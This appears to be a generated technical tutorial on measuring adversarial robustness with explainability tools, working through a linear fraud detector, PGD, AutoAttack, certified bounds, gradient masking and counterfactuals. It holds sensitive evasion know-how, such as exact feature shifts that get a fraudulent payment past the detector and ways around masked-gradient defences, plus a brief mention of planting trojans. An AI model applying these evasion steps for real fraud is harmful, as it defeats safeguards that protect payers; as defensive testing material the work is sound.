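# Using explainability tools to test how easily an adversary can manipulate a model during development

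## What is being tested, and with which tools?

A machine-learning model can classify almost every ordinary input correctly and still fail when an attacker slightly alters one. Adversarial robustness testing measures how large the alteration has to be to cause a failure. Researchers built explainability tools to show people which parts of an input a model's output depends on, or what would have had to be different for the output to change. Developers can also use these tools to look for the alterations an attacker would try, before the model goes into service.

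*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the term evasion attacks for attacks that change a model's input at the time of use, without altering the training data or the model. It traces these attacks, which are older than deep learning, to a 1988 paper and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two research groups independently showed how to produce them for neural networks by following the model's gradients.

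### Scores, decisions and a small fraud detector

A classifier computes a score f(x) from an input x, represented as a list of d numbers, and a rule turns the score into a decision. With two classes, the rule is a threshold on the score. With more than two, the model computes one score per class and the rule picks the class with the highest score. An attacker only needs to push the score across the decision boundary, the line where the decision changes.

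As an example, a fraud detector for card payments might use four features, each standardised so that 0 stands for the average payment and 1 for one standard deviation above the average.

| Feature | Weight w | Value x in this payment |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 2 | 1 |
| Account age | −1.5 | 0 |
| Recent transactions | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Device match | −0.5 | 0.4 |

Device match measures how closely the paying device resembles the ones the account holder has used before. A familiar device lowers suspicion, hence the negative weight, and so does an old account. With a constant term b = −0.5 the score is

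f(x) = w·x + b = 2(1) − 1.5(0) + 0.5(0.4) − 0.5(0.4) − 0.5 = 1.5

A positive score means "fraud", so the detector flags the payment. If the payment is indeed fraudulent, the fraudster wants a version of it that scores below zero.

Real detectors are rarely linear, and many are ensembles of decision trees. But the linear one is useful because anyone can check its numbers by hand.

### What the attacker may change

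An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input x that an attacker chooses so that the model gives a wrong output on x + δ. The limits on the change's size or the resources it requires come from a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows about the model, and can change.

The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who can only send queries and read the answers, with gray-box cases in between. Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, since recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

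A perturbation budget ε usually limits what the attacker can change. It is the largest change the threat model allows, in a stated measure of distance or cost. The literature mostly uses three such measures.

- The L1 norm, |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, is the total change over all features.
- The L2 norm, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L∞ norm (L-infinity), max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single feature.

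A change of 0.3 to one feature and −0.4 to another has size 0.7 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 0.4 in L∞. An L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every feature by up to ε, while an L1 budget of ε limits the sum of the absolute changes across all features.

For images, the usual measure is L∞ on pixel values. A budget of 8/255, common for small colour photographs, lets each colour value of each pixel shift by up to eight of its 255 steps, which people barely notice. Vassilev and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers evaded a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. Stickers change a few pixels by far more than a small L∞ budget allows, so a model that passes an L∞ test could still misclassify a sign with stickers on it.

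An attacker's limits are harder to express as a norm for tabular data, because each column has its own meaning. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, point out that a fraudster can influence the details of a transaction but not credit-bureau records, the platform's internal risk scores or the account's history. In the example above, the fraudster can pick a smaller amount but cannot make the account older. The researchers ran the following attacks with the same L∞ budget, 0.1 on the processed features. Against a neural network that predicts loan defaults, an attack that ignored the rules of the data changed many decisions, but on average only 3.7 of the successful records were valid. In the others, for instance, the monthly instalment no longer matched the loan amount, interest rate and term. When the researchers built these rules into the attack and froze the fields a borrower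 cannot edit, the average number of valid successes rose to 2,832.3. On a set of online card transactions, freezing fields cut valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3, because the network relied mostly on fields the attacker could not change.

L2 and L∞ limits also suit tabular data poorly, because they may let the attacker alter many features at once and they treat a yes-or-no field like an amount of money. *CaFA* (2025), a system for cost-aware attacks on tabular classifiers, was meant to address these problems. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, found that 33 of 53 studies took account of which features an attacker can change.

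Text can only be changed in discrete steps, as when a spammer misspells a telltale word to get a message past a filter. A budget for text therefore typically counts edited characters or words. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists misspellings, punctuation errors and swaps of words or characters as the usual perturbations. The hard constraint is that the edited message must still make sense to its reader.

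Attackers outside the laboratory may not use optimisation at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 of these as adversarial, and the attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. A norm budget, which limits the size of a perturbation, makes results comparable between models but poorly represents what these attackers do.

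### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. Contribution is relative, so most methods need a baseline input x′ for comparison. Common choices are all zeros, the average of the training data or a random training example. Many methods then divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features. Sensitivity instead measures how much the output changes when a feature changes. A feature's contribution and sensitivity can differ, so people who test models need to know which one a tool measures.

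The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to each feature. It consists of the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, each the rate at which the score changes as one feature increases and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through a neural network computes all d derivatives, and no baseline is needed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes the gradient's main weakness as saturation. Where the score has flattened out, the derivative is close to zero even for a feature that would change the output substantially if it moved further.

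Integrated gradients gets around saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The method draws a straight line from the baseline to the input, computes the gradient at points along the line (20 to 300 of them in practice), averages, and multiplies by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to exactly f(x) − f(x′). They also depend on the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey illustrate with the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets ½, while with (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct. In the second case, x₁ already has its final value in the baseline, so it contributes nothing to the change in output.

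SHAP takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let v(S) be the model's score when only the features in the set S keep their values and the rest take values from a reference. SHAP considers every order in which the features could join, notes how much the score changes when feature i joins, and averages over the orders:

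φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where N is the set of all features. An exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations and is generally out of reach beyond about 20 features. KernelSHAP approximates it by sampling subsets and fitting a regression, while TreeSHAP exploits the structure of decision trees to get exact values quickly, which suits many fraud detectors. Most versions query the model on hybrids, part payment and part reference, and some of these hybrids are combinations that never occur in real data.

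LIME treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of the input with different parts switched off, gets the model's score for each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. They depend on how LIME alters the input and measures resemblance, so two people using different settings can get different explanations of the same decision.

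Occlusion is the crudest of the five. The tester replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a reference value, records the drop in score, f(x) − f(x with that part replaced), then restores the part and moves to the next. This measures the model's response directly, but only for one part at a time. If the model can use either of two features, replacing only one changes the score little, so both look unimportant.

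### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, rather than a set of scores. The changed version receives a different output from the model and is usually as close to the original as possible. For the flagged payment, it would be a similar payment that the detector lets through, perhaps with a somewhat lower amount or from a more familiar device. A customer whose honest payment was refused can read it as a reason for the refusal. It shows a tester one way to cross the model's decision boundary and how large a change that takes. Baniecki and Biecek note that counterfactual explanations are closely related to adversarial examples but are meant to interpret the model rather than deceive it.

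### Two yardsticks: direct attacks and certified bounds

To judge whether an explanation has revealed a real weakness, a tester needs a standard that does not depend on explanations. The natural one is the robustness radius, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision on a given input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, describe it as the radius of the largest ball around the input inside which no point changes the decision. For a linear detector, a short formula gives the radius. For ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, checking robustness exactly is NP-complete, and the time it takes can increase sharply as the network grows. An early exact method could take a few hours to check a single input to a network with 300 hidden units.

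So testers approach the radius from both sides:

certified bound ≤ robustness radius ≤ size of any successful attack

The right-hand side comes from direct attacks. A direct attack searches for an adversarial perturbation by optimising the model's error, without using an explanation. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, frame the attacker's task as a maximisation: among all allowed perturbations, find the one with the highest loss L, a measure of how wrong the output is. With an L∞ budget, each step is

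x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here y is the correct label and α is the step size. The sign of the gradient determines whether each feature moves up or down, and the projection Π returns the result to the budget if a step leaves it. The tester takes a series of these steps, often from several random starting points. If any run ends in a wrong decision, the tester has a working attack, and the robustness radius is at most the size of that perturbation.

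A failed attack does not prove that a model is robust, because the search may have missed an input that fools it. Mądry and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst case. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the usual choice of loss. That choice of loss can produce gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are uninformative, so it looks robust to gradient-based tests when it is not. If a model's raw scores are very large, the probability of the correct class rounds to one and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found that almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero in one published defence. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much more accurate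 measurement, without changing any of the model's decisions.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses queries instead of gradients. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but two, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark in the field.

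The left-hand side comes from certified bounds. A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the decision on a given input, so the radius must be at least as large as that budget. In the method of Weng and colleagues, the verifier computes the range of inputs each unit of the network can receive within the budget. If the range is all positive or all negative, the unit behaves like a straight line. If the range straddles zero, the verifier encloses the unit's bent response between two parallel lines. Carrying these lines through every layer gives a lower limit on the correct class's lead over its rivals, and if that limit is above zero, the proof is complete. The enclosure at each bent unit is loose, and this looseness accumulates, so the certified bound is usually smaller than the true radius.

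*On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) observes that the size of this shortfall is poorly understood, though some measurements exist. On small networks where the exact answer was available, Weng and colleagues came within a factor of two to three of it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared certified bounds with upper bounds from PGD on networks that read handwritten digits. The certified bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller after ordinary training or training on adversarial examples, and less than 1.5 times smaller after training for provable robustness. These figures come from ten images, but a gap of that size leaves a tester with a wide range of possible values for the radius.

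Verifiers have improved since, but the networks they are tested on are still fairly small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks in this year's contest between verification tools. Several involve photograph classifiers with two to four million parameters. Another uses a network of 138 million, but in some cases lets the attacker alter only a single pixel. For vision transformers, a more recent design, the task's proposers cut the models to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and set a budget of 1/255. The shrunken models classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. Randomized smoothing is an option for larger image models. It takes the most likely prediction under random noise and can prove robustness in L2 for some inputs. The proof covers the noisy version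 of the model, which tends to be less accurate than the original.

### Why test during development

A tester on the development team knows more about the model and its data than almost any attacker. The team has the weights, so it can compute exact gradients and run PGD at full strength. It also has the training data, which supply baselines for integrated gradients and SHAP and show which records are valid. Vassilev and colleagues explain that assuming an attacker with this much knowledge tests the system against the worst case, and they want developers to try strong attacks adapted to whatever defence they have added.

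Developers can also still change the model. If a fraud detector relies too heavily on the amount, they can add features that a fraudster cannot manipulate, or use adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. They can then repeat the test. In the loan experiment of Zeng and colleagues, adversarial training raised the network's score for ranking bad loans above good ones under attack from 0.105 to 0.316, where 1 is perfect. Without the defence or an attack, the network had scored 0.308.

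Testers can also check the explainability tools themselves during development. They can plant a flaw, called a trojan, by training a copy of the model to respond to a known trigger. For example, an image classifier might be trained to give one fixed answer wherever a small patch appears. Testers then check whether an explanation picks out the patch. They use a planted flaw because, with a natural weakness, nobody knows beforehand what the explanation should show.

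## What does a feature attribution say about how far an attacker can move the output?

A development team can estimate its model's robustness radius at any input from the score and its gradient, without running an attack. The estimate is exact for a linear model, and many direct attacks repeat the same calculation. Integrated gradients and SHAP also produce one number per feature, but using those numbers in place of the gradient makes the fraud detector look almost twice as robust as it is.

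### From a gradient to a radius

For a small perturbation δ, the score changes almost as a straight line would:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + g·δ, where g = ∇f(x)

The term g·δ = g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d is the predicted change in the score. The attacker wants to make it as large as possible in the harmful direction within the budget ε, and the best way to do this depends on the norm.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction helps. Feature i adds ε|gᵢ|, so the score changes by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient g. Under an L1 budget, the attacker does best to move only the feature with the steepest slope, which changes the score by ε · max|gᵢ|. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient and changes the score by ε‖g‖₂.

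Hölder's inequality covers all these cases. It states that |g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q ‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always achieves equality. So

largest change in score within the budget ≈ ε‖g‖_q

The q-norm is the dual norm of the p-norm. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives this proof and notes that the L∞ solution, ε · sign(g), is the step taken by the fast gradient sign method, an early one-step attack. This solution is also why PGD uses only the sign of the gradient.

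To change the decision, the attacker has to use up the margin m. With two classes, m is the distance between the score and the threshold. Setting ε‖g‖_q equal to m gives

robustness radius ≈ m / ‖g‖_q

With more than two classes, m is the gap between the top class's score and another class's score, and g is the gradient of that gap. The tester computes the ratio for every other class and keeps the smallest. The class with the second-highest score does not always give the smallest ratio, because its gap may close more slowly than another class's as the input changes.

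The dual norm also explains why tiny changes to an image can move the output so far. Suppose a linear score has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise shifts every input up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.01. An attacker who chooses the direction of each shift can move it by 1, a hundred times as much. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that, in many standard networks before training, the L1 norm of the loss gradient grows with the square root of the number of inputs. In the paper's experiments, the norm still depended on the number of inputs after training, although strong regularisation weakened this effect. Gradient norms also differed strikingly between training and test data, so testers should compute them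 on inputs not used in training.

If the model is nonlinear, one such step may stop short of the boundary or overshoot it. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeats the step. At each point, it computes the margin and gradient, then moves to where the boundary would be if the model were linear. With two classes and an L2 budget, each step is −f(x)g/‖g‖₂². It stops when the decision changes, and it lengthens the final perturbation by 2% because the steps often end exactly on the boundary.

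For GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. The fast gradient sign method needed 4.7%, so a tester relying on it would have judged the network about 25 times more robust. DeepFool may not find the smallest perturbation, because it takes whichever step looks best at the time and never goes back. But like any successful attack, it gives an upper limit on the radius. The one-step formula gives neither an upper nor a lower limit unless the tester knows more about the model.

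### The radius of the fraud detector

The gradient of the linear fraud detector is its list of weights, (2, −1.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the flagged payment has a margin of 1.5.

| Budget | Dual norm of the gradient | Robustness radius | Changes to amount, account age, recent transactions and device match |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4.5 | 0.333 | −0.333, +0.333, −0.333, +0.333 |
| L2 | 2.598 | 0.577 | −0.444, +0.333, −0.111, +0.111 |
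| L1 | 2 | 0.75 | −0.75, 0, 0, 0 |

Each of these changes brings the score to exactly zero, and going any further gets the payment through. Shifting each feature by a third of a standard deviation is enough.

The calculation can account for a threat model. If the fraudster cannot change the account's age, the tester deletes that entry from the gradient before taking the norm. The L1 norm then falls to 3 and the L∞ radius rises to 0.5. If some features cost more to change than others, the tester divides each entry of the gradient by the cost of a unit change in that feature.

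### Why a feature with zero attribution can matter

For a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so the formula for integrated gradients reduces to

IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

With a baseline of all zeros, the attributions for the flagged payment are (2, 0, 0.2, −0.2). They add up to 2, the difference between the payment's score of 1.5 and the baseline's score of −0.5.

SHAP gives the same four numbers. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, states that for a linear model with independent features the values are wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where E[xᵢ] is the feature's average. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives a short proof. When feature i becomes known, its average contribution wᵢE[xᵢ] is replaced by its actual contribution wᵢxᵢ. The difference is the same whichever features were already known, so averaging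 over the orders in which features are added doesn't change it. The fraud detector's features are standardised, so their averages are zero and the values are wᵢxᵢ. The formula no longer holds if the features are dependent and SHAP accounts for this.

Other methods have the same problem. Occlusion with a reference value of zero produces the same attributions, as does LIME if switching a feature off sets it to zero. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that any method satisfying three common axioms must multiply the gradient by the input in this way when the model is linear. Two of the axioms are completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to f(x) − f(x′), and linearity, which requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of each model's attributions.

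The last column below shows the score after a change of one standard deviation to a single feature, in the fraudster's favour.

| Feature | Attribution | Gradient | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 2 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Account age | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Recent transactions | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Device match | −0.2 | −0.5 | 1 |

Account age has an attribution of zero because this account is of average age, like the baseline, so its age contributes nothing to the difference between the two scores. Yet if the same payment came from an account one standard deviation older, the score would drop to the threshold. The fraudster cannot make an account older but may be able to steal an older one. A tester who ranked features by attribution would check account age last, although it is the second most useful feature to an attacker.

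The same error makes the estimated radius too large. The absolute attributions add up to 2.4, and dividing the margin by 2.4 instead of 4.5 gives an L∞ radius of 0.625. A tester who needed the detector to withstand a budget of 0.5 would pass it, even though a perturbation slightly larger than 0.333 is enough to fool it.

If the baseline account were one standard deviation older than average, account age would get an attribution of 1.5, while its gradient would stay at −1.5. For a linear model, a tester could recover each weight by dividing the attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, but with a baseline of average age, this means dividing zero by zero for account age. For a nonlinear model, the division gives only an average slope between the baseline and the input, which may be quite different from the slope at the input.

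*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls attributions "local" if they describe how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, and "global" if they measure a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) considers plain gradients unsuitable for explaining a feature's effect on a prediction because they measure sensitivity. That objection is fair if the goal is to explain why the detector flagged the payment, but someone testing what an attacker could do needs to know the sensitivity.

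Completeness can give an upper limit on robustness. The attributions add up to the change in score between the baseline and the input, so if the baseline gets a different decision, a continuous score must cross the threshold somewhere on the line between them. The fraud detector's baseline scores −0.5, and the crossing is three quarters of the way from the payment to the baseline. The largest change to any feature at that point is 0.75, so the L∞ radius is at most 0.75. The true radius is less than half of that.

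### When the straight-line estimate fails

The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same from the input to the boundary. If the score curves on the way, the estimate may be much too large. For example, a model with one feature t and score f(t) = 1 − t² has a score of 0.99 and a slope of −0.2 at t = 0.1, so the estimated radius is 0.99/0.2 = 4.95. The boundary is at t = 1, which is 0.9 away. Curvature in the other direction makes the estimate too small. For f(t) = t² − 0.01 at t = 1, the formula gives 0.495, but the true distance is again 0.9.

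A tester who knows how fast the gradient can change can correct for this. Suppose the gradient never changes by more than β per unit of L2 distance. Within a distance r, the score can then fall by at most

‖g‖₂ r + βr²/2

Setting this equal to the margin and solving for r gives a certified bound. In the first example β is 2, so 0.2r + r² = 0.99 and r = 0.9, which happens to be the exact radius. For deep networks, a provable value of β is usually so large that the guaranteed radius is very small.

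Without some limit of this sort, a single gradient may give no information about the model's other outputs. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on randomly chosen inputs that the prediction alone had not ruled out. The paper proves that the gradient is uninformative to a user who knows only that the score is differentiable. For any such function and any finite sample of inputs, one can reshape the function in a tiny region around x to produce any gradient without changing its values on the sample. Limiting the gradient's size alone does not prevent this, but also limiting how fast it changes does.

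Their results for decision trees matter more to a fraud team. A tree's score is constant between its splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input, and the formula divides by zero. SHAP still gives nonzero values for trees, but Günther and colleagues prove that these are uninformative if the trees can be arbitrarily deep. The SHAP values at x depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x. A deep enough tree can isolate any sample of other points in tiny leaves that contain no point sharing a coordinate with x. It can then give the sample any outputs without changing the explanation. Limiting the depth makes SHAP informative again, but only in the sense that the explanation rules something out, which may be far less than a tester needs to estimate a radius.

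Saturated outputs cause a different error, which is easier to avoid. Many classifiers convert the raw score into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which flattens out near 0 and 1. The flagged payment has a fraud probability of 0.818, and the threshold is 0.5. If the tester applies the formula to the probability instead of the raw score, the estimated L∞ radius is 0.473 instead of 0.333. Multiplying all the weights and the constant term by 10 changes neither the decisions nor the true radius, but it moves the probability so close to 1 that its gradient almost vanishes, and the estimate rises to about 36,000 standard deviations. Applying the formula to the raw score still gives 15/45 = 0.333.

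Integrated gradients handles saturation, but it does not recover the radius. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Beyond x = 1 the gradient is zero, but integrated gradients with a baseline of zero assigns the feature the full change of 1. A tester can learn from this that moving the feature all the way to the baseline would lower the score, but not how far the feature has to move before the score starts to fall.

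### Gradient masking

Gradient masking can come from saturation, but a model's designer can also cause it, intentionally or not. Suppose a team adds a step to the fraud detector that rounds every feature to one decimal place, hoping to erase small perturbations. The rounded detector is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient at the flagged payment is zero and the estimated radius is infinite. PGD also fails, because the sign of zero is zero and the attack never takes a step. Yet the detector is barely more robust. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the fraudster can change the features from (1, 0, 0.4, 0.4) to (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0.8). Rounding doesn't change these values, and the score is −0.3.

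Published defences have failed for the same reason. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were meant to withstand white-box attackers, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on uninformative gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the original papers' budgets. Accuracy fell to zero for four defences, to 5% and 9% for two more, and to 55% for the seventh. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on uninformative gradients, kept an accuracy of 47% on small colour photographs.

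Athalye and colleagues found three mechanisms and a way around each.

- Some defences contain an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the model normally but computes the gradient as if that operation were a smooth one that does nearly the same thing. On the rounded fraud detector, the attacker can pretend that rounding returns its input unchanged. This restores the weights as the gradient, and the attack works.
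- Some defences add randomness, so the gradient from a single run is unreliable. The attacker averages it over many runs.
- Some defences pass the input through a long series of computations before classifying it, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, chosen so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the series.

They also listed five signs that an attack may be failing for reasons other than the model's robustness. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or a black-box attack better than a white-box one. An attack with no limit on its budget may fail on some inputs. Random sampling may find adversarial perturbations that gradient-based attacks miss. A larger budget may not lead to more successes.

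Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat them as a complete test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that this is a mistake, especially for defences that inject random noise into the network. A model can show none of the five signs and still appear robust because its gradients are masked.

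A gradient near zero can therefore mean either that the model hardly responds to a feature or that the derivative is a poor guide to its response. To find out which, the tester can change the feature by about as much as the budget allows and run the model again. The rounded detector's gradient was zero, but lowering the amount by 0.4 reduces its score by 0.8, a slope of 2.

### The impossibility theorem

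Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that the problem behind the zero attribution for account age extends well beyond that one payment and baseline. Suppose a tester wants to choose between two hypotheses about a model near a given input, for instance that reducing the amount by half a standard deviation lowers the score, or that it does not. The tester sees the attribution and can apply any decision rule to it.

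The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are, and that the class of possible models is moderately rich, as neural networks easily are. Under these assumptions, the attribution can fail to improve on random guessing. A tester who ignores the attribution and picks the first hypothesis 70% of the time will be right in 70% of cases when it is true and 30% when it is false, for a total of 100%. In the worst case, no rule based on the attribution achieves a higher total.

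The proof works by building models that have the same attributions but behave differently near the input. If the score is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, and h is the term for the amount, then completeness and linearity give the amount an attribution of h(x) − h(x′). This depends on h at only two points, and a flexible model can behave in any way between them. The three versions of the fraud detector below differ only in how they use the amount t, which is 1 for the payment and 0 for the baseline.

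| Term for the amount | Attribution | Slope at the payment | Score if the amount falls by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2t | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| min(4t, 2) | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| min(6t, 4 − 2t) | 2 | −2 | 2.5 |

All three detectors score the payment at 1.5 and the baseline at −0.5, with attributions of (2, 0, 0.2, −0.2). A small ReLU network can represent any of them. But reducing the amount lowers the first detector's score, leaves the second's unchanged and raises the third's. A rule based only on the attributions has to treat all three alike. If it predicts "the score falls" with probability p, it is right with probability p for the first detector and 1 − p for each of the other two, so these two success rates add up to 1. Averaging over many baselines, as SHAP usually does, does not remove the problem, because a richer model's output can change at other inputs in a way that keeps the average the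 same.

The theorem concerns what a tester can infer from an attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That summary is wrong, because integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. Training is not designed to produce models that mislead a tester, so attributions may still be a useful guide to how many trained models behave, though this needs to be tested by experiment. The theorem does not apply to simple classes such as linear models, where the tester can work out the slope from the attribution as long as the feature differs from its baseline. It also does not settle the case of conditional SHAP, which fills in missing features with values that are plausible given the known ones.

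The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. For small enough changes, the gradient correctly separates the three detectors, as the slopes in the table show. For larger changes, it can also fail. The second detector has a slope of zero with respect to the amount, but once the amount has fallen by more than 0.5, the detector's score drops by 4 for every further unit, so reducing the amount by 0.875 brings the score to the threshold.

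The tester can also query the model directly, which the theorem does not rule out. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, once the question is precise, simply evaluating the model many times can outperform many more complex attribution methods. Here, the tester can distinguish the three detectors with a single query, by reducing the amount by 0.5 and reading the new score. Integrated gradients gives the same information if the tester uses that reduced payment as the baseline, because the attribution for the amount is then the difference between the two scores, but it takes more computation than the query.

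Random queries are less effective when few of the allowed perturbations change the decision. If one in a thousand does, 3,000 random queries have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one in a million does, the tester needs about three million queries for the same chance. In images the share can be far smaller, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out, while those of an attacker's changes add up. The tester then needs a search that uses information about the model to decide where to look next, as direct attacks do with the gradient.

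## How do counterfactual explanations measure the distance to a wrong decision?

The distance from an input to its nearest counterfactual is the robustness radius. Methods for generating counterfactuals and methods for attacking models solve almost the same optimisation problem, and on a linear model they find the same point. They differ in which changes they allow and whether the new decision has to be wrong, so a tester who measures robustness with a counterfactual method needs to check both.

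### One point on the boundary

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, write their method as a search for the x′ that minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

Here s is the target score, which is zero for the fraud detector, d is a distance and λ sets how heavily the distance counts. The Carlini-Wagner attack, also from 2017, minimises

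c · ℓ(x′) + d(x, x′)

The loss ℓ is positive while the model keeps its decision and zero once the decision changes.

For a linear score, a few lines of calculus show that both methods reach the same point as DeepFool. Let d be the squared L2 distance and let δ = x′ − x. Setting the derivative of Wachter's objective to zero gives

δ = −f(x) · w / (λ + ‖w‖₂²)

and the score after this change is f(x) · λ / (λ + ‖w‖₂²). For the flagged payment, f(x) is 1.5 and ‖w‖₂² is 6.75. With λ = 1 the new score is 0.19, so the detector still flags the payment. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.02. As λ goes to zero, the score goes to zero and δ approaches −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which is exactly DeepFool's step.

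The Carlini-Wagner attack reaches the same point slightly differently. With ℓ = max(0, f(x′)), the best perturbation is −(c/2)w while the score stays positive. The perturbed input reaches the boundary at c = 2f(x)/‖w‖₂², which is 0.444 for this payment. It stays there for any larger c, because going further adds distance without reducing the loss. The weight on distance relative to the loss is 1/c, so a large c corresponds to a small λ.

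Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the same formula for Wachter's method, but they also give a positive λ at which the method lands exactly on the boundary. The formula rules this out because the remaining score is zero only if λ is zero. A tester who uses this objective should lower λ in stages and then move the result slightly past the boundary, checking the decision each time.

Real models are not linear, so Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the methods on data. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks on COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records, and Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. For each person, they measured the rank correlation between the changes that two methods made to the features. A correlation of 1 means both methods put the features in the same order. The average correlations between Wachter's method and the two gradient-based attacks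 ranged from 0.88 to 0.97.

They also tested two methods that search with a generative model, which has learned to produce records resembling the training data. One generates explanations and the other generates attacks, and their correlations with each other ranged from 0.90 to 1.00. Correlations between a gradient-based method and a generative one were lower, from 0.57 to 0.86. So the correlations depended more on whether a method required realistic records than on whether its purpose was to explain or to attack.

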